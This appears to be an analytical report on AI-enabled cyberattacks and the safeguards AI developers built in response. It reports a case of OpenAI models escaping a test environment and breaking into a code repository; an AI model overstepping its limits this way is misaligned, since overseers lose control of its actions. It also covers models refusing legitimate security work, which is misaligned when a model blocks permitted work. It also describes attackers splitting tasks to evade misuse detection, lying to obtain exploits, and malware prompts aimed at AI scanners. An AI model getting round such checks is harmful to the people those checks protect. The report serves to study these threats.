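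The clearest accounts of autonomous intrusion involve criminals and an activist. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. A Russian-speaking criminal used agents that, without supervision, searched live websites for weaknesses and exploited them in the same run. A French-speaking activist used agents to target 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14.

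In other cases the agents were autonomous in only part of the operation. The Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it was no longer detected. But a person still chose each target.

A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had agents search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and the agents found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. They worked on lab copies of the products, so this counts as automated preparation for attacks, not autonomous intrusion.

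Anthropic also saw a good deal of ordinary assistance, such as help writing malware and phishing kits. It noted that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Autonomy is a poor measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Different kinds of attacker used the method in these cases, but the cases don't establish how common it is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and warned that they weren't typical. Attackers can now download much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build. Anthropic says that several of the operations used publicly available frameworks for running hacking agents, such as PentAGI, or software derived from them.

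The newer cases are easier to check than GTG-1002 because of the published indicators, but a network address can only help confirm a break-in, not whether a person or an agent chose the commands. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of theft and malware delivery that Anthropic says the Russian group also used. The report helps corroborate the method, though not Claude's part in it.

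TrendAI's *Nation‑Aligned APTs in 2025* (2026) also reports that some state-aligned hackers use AI-assisted and semi-autonomous methods. This general finding fits Anthropic's account of the trend but doesn't confirm how much an agent did in any one attack. The evidence for that still comes largely from Anthropic.

### Grading the four claims

The attribution to a Chinese state group is plausible. Anthropic has described the right kinds of evidence, and the main counterargument, that Chinese spies wouldn't use Claude, is weak. The attribution would be well supported if another firm recognised the infrastructure and publicly confirmed who was behind it.

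The figure of 80 to 90 percent is unverified. Claude plausibly did most of the hands-on work, given the timed examples and what agents have done in tests, but the published material isn't enough to tell whether its share was 85 percent or 60.

The claim in the report's title is well supported if Anthropic described Claude's role accurately. Critics pointed to earlier cases of AI assistance, but not to an earlier published espionage campaign in which an agent did most of the work. The August extortion case weakens the broader claim about cyberattacks in general, which is only plausible.

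AI plausibly helped the attackers do more than they could have with existing automated tools, but how much more is unverified. The 2026 cases strengthen the claim somewhat, since a lone activist got into 14 organisations with the help of AI agents. However, Anthropic can't observe what the same person would have managed with ordinary scripts.

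## Malware that queries language models while it runs

Google published its November 2025 report eight days before Anthropic's. Some of Google's evidence is easier to check, because other security firms can obtain and analyze malware samples, whereas Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 rests on private logs. Ukraine's government had also described the most important of Google's samples in July. Google's critics therefore argued mostly about how much its findings mattered.

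### How model-calling malware works

An ordinary malicious program carries all its instructions with it. Its author decides in advance which files it will look for and which commands it will run. Signature scanners, a common kind of antivirus software, depend on this. They compare files with fingerprints and code patterns from known malware and block any that match.

Model-calling malware carries only some of its instructions and gets the rest from a language model. While running on the victim's computer, it sends the model a stored prompt over the internet. The prompt describes in plain language what the attacker wants done, and the malware runs the commands or code it receives in reply. It usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets software use another company's service, and it needs an access key to do so.

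The main attraction for an attacker is that a model can write the same function in many ways, so a scanner that recognises one version may miss the next. The harmful commands also aren't in the file when a scanner first reads it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, IBM's X-Force security team said attackers could also change tactics during an intrusion without sending new malware.

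Malware was altering its own code long before language models existed, as CivAI's *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware* notes. A model is therefore worth using only if it outperforms existing scrambling tools, and it introduces several new weaknesses.

The malware stops working properly if it can't connect to the model. On a network where nobody else uses that AI service, the connection may also reveal the malware. The company that runs the model can revoke the access key, which investigators can often find inside the malware. The prompt is usually fixed text, so a scanner can search for it.

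An attacker can test ordinary code before sending it out, but code that malware requests from a model may run for the first time on the victim's machine. The code may contain a mistake, or the model may refuse to write it.

### The five families

Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with what it called novel AI capabilities. A family is a set of samples that share most of their code.

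| Family | Function | Model | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face | In live operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' access tokens and looks for other secrets | AI tools already on the victim's machine | In live operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Lets an attacker control a machine remotely | None; it carries prompts aimed at AI-based security tools | In live operations |
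| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy and aims to rewrite its own code | Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Searches, steals and encrypts files for ransom | A language model that Google did not name | Experimental |

The list makes the change look broader than it was because it includes FRUITSHELL, whose prompts are meant to get past security products that use a model to inspect suspicious files. FRUITSHELL doesn't obtain instructions from a model.

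QUIETVAULT uses a model through the victim's own software. It prompts AI command-line tools that it finds on the infected machine to search for more secrets, so the attacker does not need an access key. The requests presumably come from a legitimate customer's account, so an AI developer that banned the account would punish the victim.

PROMPTSTEAL is therefore the only family in live use that contacted a model itself and ran the commands it received. Google said it had not seen such malware in live operations before.

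### PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). A week later, CERT-UA published the advisory *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). LAMEHUG is CERT-UA's name for the malware that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL.

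The attackers had taken over an email account and used it to pose as a ministry representative. They attached a compressed folder containing a program disguised as a PDF. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, explains that the program gathered basic facts about the computer. It then searched the user's main folders for office documents, text files and PDFs, and sent them out. The attackers controlled it through legitimate websites they had hacked. Security Affairs' *LameHug* adds that CERT-UA found two variants, with different methods of stealing the data.

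Google described other samples that posed as an image generator. While they guided the user through creating pictures, they requested commands in the background from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available models, using access tokens that Google thought the attackers had probably stolen.

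CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group connected to Russian military intelligence. It gave no reasons, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). Google named APT28 without qualification but didn't explain its attribution either. Their agreement is some evidence for the attribution, since both organisations follow the group closely, but Google may have relied partly on CERT-UA's work.

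The model contributed little. The malware used one prompt to get commands for collecting system information and another to get commands for copying documents. It ran the commands without checking them, then sent the results to the attackers. According to Google, no results went back to the model, so the model could not adapt its commands to what was on the machine. GTG-1002's software, by contrast, used each result to shape the next request.

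APT28 has plenty of competent programmers, any of whom could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands in advance. The group may have used a model to keep the commands out of the file, or to try out the technique on real targets. Google found that newer samples had obfuscated (deliberately hard-to-read) code and a different way of communicating with the malware's operators. APT28 evidently considered the program worth developing, and seems to have decided that using a model didn't hide it well enough.

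### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK

In early June 2025, Google found PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other malware) that runs a harmless-looking installer to distract the user. Unusually, it also has a module, which its author named "Thinking Robot", that periodically queries Gemini for new code to help it evade antivirus software. Google listed this self-rewriting as PROMPTFLUX's main capability.

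Google found that PROMPTFLUX's developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the malware's code with Gemini's version. The malware only saved Gemini's answers in a log, and a separate mechanism limited how often it could contact the model. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network.

A second version had instructions for Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. Each rewrite would have to preserve the decoy, the access key and the rewriting function itself, so one bad rewrite could disable that copy for good. Google gave no failure rate, but if 99 percent of rewrites succeeded, about 79 percent of copies would still work after a day, and fewer than one in five after a week.

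The author had also set PROMPTFLUX to use the newest stable release of its Gemini model, so that the malware would keep working after Google retired older ones. This meant that any improvement in a newer release's refusals would also apply to the malware's requests. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware and used the case to strengthen Gemini's safeguards. It didn't identify the author, but the file names resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use to trick a wide range of people.

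Researchers at New York University's engineering school built PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept, according to the school's notice, NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, was the lead author of their paper. The security firm ESET found the program and at first mistook it for an active threat. The school has an interest in claiming credit, but Google also labelled PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept, so the academic origin seems secure. The program shows that skilled researchers could build ransomware of this kind in 2025, but not that any attacker had done so.

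### How crude the samples were

On the day Google published its findings, the technology site Ars Technica ran a dismissive article, *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025). The headline goes too far, since Google had seen three of the families in live operations. "AI-developed" is also misleading, because Google had singled these families out for how they used or targeted AI while running, regardless of who wrote them.

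*AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), an article in the security publication Assured Intelligence, contains more detailed criticism. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, called the discoveries "pretty minor" and cited an argument by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who has since partly redacted the post in which he made it. Hutchins argued that PROMPTFLUX contains no method of its own for evading antivirus software, so it has to get one from Gemini, which doesn't know one either. This was a good objection to PROMPTFLUX as Google found it, using a small Gemini model from an older generation, but it will weaken as models improve.

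Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 said that more than a third of leading scanners flagged PROMPTLOCK and more than half flagged QUIETVAULT. These figures show that some scanners could detect each program despite its use of a model. They are less reassuring than he suggested, though, because well over half of the scanners may have missed PROMPTLOCK.

David Sancho, a researcher at Trend Micro, argued that the malware was fragile because it depended on another company's API. He said Google had already disabled the keys, so new infections wouldn't work, and he expected the same to happen to later malware. He was right about PROMPTFLUX, but he described all the samples as calling Gemini, and according to Google only PROMPTFLUX did. PROMPTSTEAL used Hugging Face tokens, which Google couldn't disable.

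Google conceded much of the sceptics' case. It called the technique nascent, described some of the samples as experimental, and presented them as an early sign of what attackers might do. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of it was experimental but was "a step forward from hypothetical". Google's wording varied, however. In the summary of its report, it wrote that attackers "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", whereas Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that they were experimenting with doing so. Joyce's version fits the samples better.

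### What Google reported in 2026

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported another malware family, HONESTCUE, which it had first seen in September 2025. HONESTCUE gets the source code for its second stage, the part that downloads and starts further malware, from Gemini. It runs that code in memory without saving it to disk, which leaves less for a scanner to examine.

The analysts suspected that a single developer or a small group with modest skills had written the malware, and that it was probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. One user had uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against multiple antivirus products. More generally, the analysts had found no experimental AI technique that brought "revolutionary paradigm shifts", and no state-backed group that had gained a breakthrough capability.

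HONESTCUE's prompts are harder for a developer to recognize as malicious than those of PROMPTFLUX. Requests for help evading antivirus software, like PROMPTFLUX's, are suspicious in themselves, but HONESTCUE's prompts describe things that ordinary programs do, such as downloading a file and opening it. Google thought it unlikely that anyone would judge them malicious without knowing about the malware. GTG-1002 had exploited the same difficulty by splitting its work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

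PROMPTSPY, a more capable Android backdoor that ESET had first identified, appeared in Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini's reply specifies where to tap or swipe, the malware performs the gesture, and the process repeats. Because the model responds to conditions on the victim's device, PROMPTSPY is much closer to an autonomous agent than PROMPTSTEAL is.

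ESET's public findings described Gemini being used only to keep the malicious app open. Google believed the app's developers had planned for other uses, because they supplied the goal separately from the fixed prompt. Google disabled the assets linked to PROMPTSPY and found no infected apps on its Play store, but it gave no count of infected phones. The case is therefore better evidence of what attackers can build than of how much damage such malware has done.

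Attackers can also get some of the benefits of AI without malware that contacts a model from the victim's machine. In the same report, Google described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations by hackers with suspected links to Russia. The attackers had apparently used a model to write large amounts of harmless filler that disguised the malicious code before they sent it. LONGSTREAM's filler includes 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. Malware made this way doesn't need to carry an access key, and the attackers can test it in advance.

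Google also reported its first case of criminals using an exploit, probably developed with AI, for a previously unknown software flaw. The flaw let someone with a valid password bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's style, which included tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score, but its analysts didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the criminals' plan, and may have prevented a mass attack.

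By September, the most striking cases involved agents that ran operations from outside the victim's device. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attack from Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report in which intruders had AI agents plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. CyberInsider reports that a financially motivated attacker had combined an AI coding chatbot with ready-made instructions for agents. Google drew its findings from investigations at victim organisations as well as from its own platforms, so they have a broader base than Anthropic's logs.

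Google Threat Intelligence Group continued this line of reporting on 16 November 2026 with *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which opens by describing attackers' growing use of autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Google's accompanying post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), says that the era of autonomous attacks has arrived, but it also promotes a Google security product, so the claim deserves some caution.

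The shift makes practical sense because an agent that runs on the attacker's own equipment can retry a failed step and doesn't leave an access key on the victim's computer for investigators to find. On the evidence so far, GTG-1002's method has become more important than malware with a prompt inside it.

### What a developer can cut off

A company that hosts its own model can cut off an attacker's access. OpenAI did so after Microsoft's researchers found a backdoor called SesameOp in July 2025, as Decipher's *Google* (2025) recounts. SesameOp used an OpenAI service to store and relay its operators' commands. It wasn't model-calling malware, because the commands came from people, but it also depended on an API key. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated together, and OpenAI disabled the key and the account.

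Attackers have since made such measures less effective. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key without reinstalling the malware. In May 2026, Google also described China-linked groups that used software to pool accounts from Gemini, Claude and OpenAI, or tried to open new ones automatically.

Some intruders use a victim's account instead. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google's September report in which an attacker used an exposed access token to enter an organisation's cloud system. The attacker then turned on AI services and requested more graphics hardware to keep running models at the victim's expense. The company providing those services could mistake this for a customer expanding its use of AI.

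In all these cases, the developer or cloud provider can still cut off access to the model. This is much harder with an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Hugging Face could revoke the tokens that PROMPTSTEAL used, but APT28 could steal others or run the model on its own server. Alibaba can't recall copies already downloaded.

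The "32B" in Qwen's name stands for 32 billion parameters, which take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. That is too much for most office computers, so an attacker who wanted to run the model privately would probably put it on a rented server and have the malware connect to it. Defenders might still notice and block that connection, but no AI company would see the prompts.

Safety frameworks have the same limit, because a promise by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to withhold a dangerous capability covers only that company's models. A developer can apply its thresholds before it publishes a model's weights, but it can't enforce later safeguards on copies that other people run. Much stricter policies at all three companies in early 2025 wouldn't have affected PROMPTSTEAL, because none of the three supplied its model.

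Hosted models still matter to attackers, however. When Google published its November 2025 report, Billy Leonard, a technical lead in its threat-intelligence group, said that safeguards had driven many criminals to unrestricted models sold underground. But in Google's February update, analysts reported that Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. They concluded that attackers struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead.

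Attackers lose more by switching to an open-weight model for some tasks than for others. Qwen was good enough to write the few Windows commands PROMPTSTEAL needed. A long intrusion across several networks requires a far more capable model, and GTG-1002 chose Claude for that even though Anthropic could monitor and ban its accounts. Stricter safeguards on hosted models are therefore more likely to hinder campaigns like GTG-1002's than malware like PROMPTSTEAL, at least while hosted models remain better at long intrusions.

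## What changed in detection, blocking and access

Anthropic could close GTG-1002's accounts because the group used a model that Anthropic hosts. Recognising the accounts was harder because the group's software split each intrusion into steps that Anthropic said "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic's Logan Graham told Congress that the group had also spread the work over many accounts.

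A developer trying to connect the steps might, for example, look for several new accounts working on the same organisation's network around the clock. It would have to keep records of customers' activity long enough to compare them, and accept some false alarms, because a legitimate security-testing firm with several employees can produce the same pattern.

### What false alarms cost

When nearly all users are honest, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a developer handles 1,000,000 security-related sessions, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. This produces 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

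The harm depends on how the developer handles the alarms. If analysts spend ten minutes on each one, they need almost 1,700 hours, most of a year's work for one person. If the system blocks every flagged session, it interrupts 9,999 honest sessions to stop 99 malicious ones. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then more attackers get through.

If a second check had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, it would cut the alarms to about 98 true ones and 100 false ones. But a second classifier that reads the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes, because an honest penetration tester's request looks like an attacker's. The second check needs other evidence, such as the account's history, its links to other accounts or proof of who the user is.

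### Anthropic's move from bans to automatic blocking

In its November 2025 report, Anthropic tied its first changes to the campaign, writing that the investigation "prompted a significant response." It banned accounts and improved its classifiers, and was building prototypes for early detection and developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. It didn't say how much sooner the new systems would have caught the group.

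Anthropic gave a new model's abilities as the reason for its next step. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported using Claude to find more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They were announcing Claude Opus 4.6, which was notably better at this than earlier models, along with a set of probes for detecting cyber misuse. A probe looks for signs of a particular harm in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while generating a response. The team called its safeguards "essential to managing the dual-use risk this creates", meaning that the same skill serves both attackers and defenders.

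In principle, a probe can detect misuse that a prompt's wording conceals. But it examines the model during a single response, so analysts would have to combine results from many accounts to find a campaign like GTG-1002's.

Carlini and colleagues also said that Anthropic might start blocking malicious traffic in real time. Unlike a ban, a block can stop the request itself, but no analyst reviews it first, so every false alarm affects a customer. The team expected blocking to "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work" and offered to work with security researchers on the problem.

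Anthropic introduced automatic blocking in April with Claude Opus 4.7. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page for customers, divides the blocked requests into two categories. Anthropic prohibited work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and customers couldn't apply for an exemption. It also blocked "high risk dual use" work by default, including exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, but defenders could apply to have those blocks lifted through a new, free Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. The company cited only its "ongoing safety commitments" as the reason for the blocks.

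As written, these rules would have stopped much of what GTG-1002 asked for. The group had persuaded Claude to write exploits by claiming to work for security firms. Under the new rules, making that claim in a conversation would not have been enough if the classifier had flagged the request as exploit development.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Also in April 2026, Anthropic went further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported that selected firms would get the model to prepare their defences. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and chose organisations that secure the most critical software.

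The company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It later wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. This reasoning is based on what attackers might soon have rather than on any particular case of misuse.

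Limiting a model to a small group of known organisations largely avoids the false-alarm problem. But it also excludes honest defenders the developer hasn't chosen, including many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners used the model to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic itself found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied figures.

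These numbers support Anthropic's claim that defenders would benefit from a head start. They don't show how many of the flaws attackers would have found in the meantime, or how many the partners have fixed.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public received Claude Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. The company says it moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

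In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company knew the larger margin would frustrate users but accepted that in order to make the model's other abilities widely available.

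When Fable 5 blocks a request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user, which softens the effect of a false alarm. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. That figure covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and it is a share of all sessions, including those unrelated to these subjects. If one session in twenty involved security work, a rate just under 5 percent could mean that nearly every security session had a request blocked.

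Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

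Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it named the models, including three from other companies. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

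The immediate cause of this round of tightening was a government order prompted by researchers who had tested the safeguards, not an attack by criminals or spies or a new measurement of what the model could do.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over the Amazon finding showed that a developer and a government could disagree about how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic said that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent, and that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

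Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on the draft on 3 July. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four things:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
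- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the level. Assessors may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

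Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon finding would presumably also score low by this measure, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce it.

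The scale is therefore meant to measure uplift, which nobody could establish for GTG-1002. Uplift is easier to measure in testing, because a tester can give several models the same task and compare the results, which isn't possible with a past espionage campaign.

When it published the draft, Anthropic also divided cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It put penetration testing in the "high-risk dual use" category and said it expected to block such work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

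### Verifying the user

Anthropic tried two kinds of control in the following months. The first, in August, let people use Mythos 5 without prompting it directly. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, could choose Mythos 5 to run the scan, and they received a list of findings and suggested fixes. They couldn't tell the model to write an exploit. Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when users can access a model directly and steer it, and much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch.

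The other control was to verify more people. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, sets out the rules:

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
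| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic said the program exists because cyber capabilities are dual-use. It wrote that its generally available models "block most cyber work" to limit what malicious users can do, but that defenders also need the most powerful capabilities.

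Individual applicants may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Testing firms that want Red Team Access must provide outside evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead offer a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

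These checks address the lie that GTG-1002 told, and they also reduce false alarms. Suppose the developer in the invented example verified the users behind 900,000 honest sessions and exempted them from the detector, and no attacker passed the checks. The detector would then wrongly flag 999 sessions instead of 9,999.

Verification gives attackers more reason to steal an account, so Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication. From 15 December 2026, even members in the lowest tier must use a phishing-resistant form. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, because linking requests across sessions would be hard without stored records. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention, so it can't review every member's past activity to the same extent.

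Anthropic tested how its access tiers change what Claude Opus 5.5 will do, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). It ran ten multi-stage hacking challenges five times each at each level of access. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

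The results show that the tiers separate users sharply on this kind of task. The results don't measure how often Defense Access interferes with legitimate defensive work, because the challenges test offensive operations, which that tier mostly isn't meant to allow. To measure that, Anthropic would need a similar test of legitimate defensive requests.

### Google's response to the malware it found

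Google described its changes in less detail but linked them more directly to misuse. After disabling the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX, it used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and the Gemini model. In 2026 it also disabled the assets linked to PROMPTSPY.

Google acted in each case because it had seen somebody using its model in malware. Retraining should help less against malware like HONESTCUE, whose prompts look harmless. Google gave no figures for how much its classifiers had improved, so outsiders can't tell how much difference either case made.

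### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI announced a trusted-access programme on 10 December 2025, four weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) pointed to the results of OpenAI's own models on capture-the-flag tests, which had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, and didn't mention the campaign. OpenAI was now planning as though each new model could reach the High level in its safety framework.

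The company already monitored its products for malicious cyber activity. When something looked unsafe, it might block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement. For the new programme, it was still deciding which capabilities to offer everyone and which to restrict to qualified defenders.

The pilot began on 5 February 2026 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was "taking a precautionary approach". Classifiers send high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2, according to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for software developers. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

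In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to identify its users because a request to find vulnerabilities in code might come from the person who has to fix them or from someone planning to exploit them. It acknowledged that restrictions had caused trouble for people acting in good faith. Its programme was meant to reduce that trouble while still prohibiting data theft, creating malware and unauthorised testing.

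By 14 April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave the most thoroughly vetted users access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

OpenAI's explanation had also changed slightly since December. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) still emphasised the growing capabilities of OpenAI's models, but added that attackers "are experimenting with novel AI-driven approaches" and concluded that "safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold". OpenAI named no incident, so this is evidence that it was taking misuse in general into account, but not that GTG-1002 in particular had influenced it.

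In May, OpenAI set out three levels of access for its next model, GPT-5.5. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards. Verified defenders met fewer refusals when they analysed malware or checked a patch. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that this version was mainly more permissive and not significantly more capable.

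OpenAI reorganised access again on 10 August under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. A few days earlier, it had delayed a more capable model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. Most defenders would start with Daybreak Blue, which gives them the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that normally screen security requests. Those who do advanced vulnerability research or authorised attacks can apply for Daybreak Red and its specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

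OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the company's models respond to advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent.

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because the model had learned in training to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a different model to help vetted users with such work. For the same reason, Daybreak Blue gives users less additional access than the phrase "without the classifiers" might suggest, at least for offensive security work.

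OpenAI has steadily tightened its requirements for trusted users. From June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security, and from September all individual Daybreak accounts had to use hardware security keys. In November, OpenAI added identity checks and monitoring when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The model also has to check in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

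Some of these measures protect against the model as well as its user. During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. OpenAI included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training and added monitoring for models that break rules. An attacker's misuse of Claude Code is very unlikely to have prompted these changes.

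OpenAI is building some of its limits into products, much as Anthropic did with Claude Security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes Daybreak Red Team, a testing service that runs its agents in isolated environments and controls which applications they can reach. These limits are more reliable than a user's promise to test only authorised systems, but someone still has to set them correctly.

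### Complaints from security researchers

The safeguards have frustrated many of the defenders they were meant to help. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had encountered "persistent refusals" even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had made for vetted users. That model completed only 57.3 percent of requests on OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed a much higher share, as the solution.

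Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. He said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum, and that the model had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published his comment in its announcement, so it isn't a neutral sample of customers' opinions, but it gives some idea of how refusals can delay a specialist's work.

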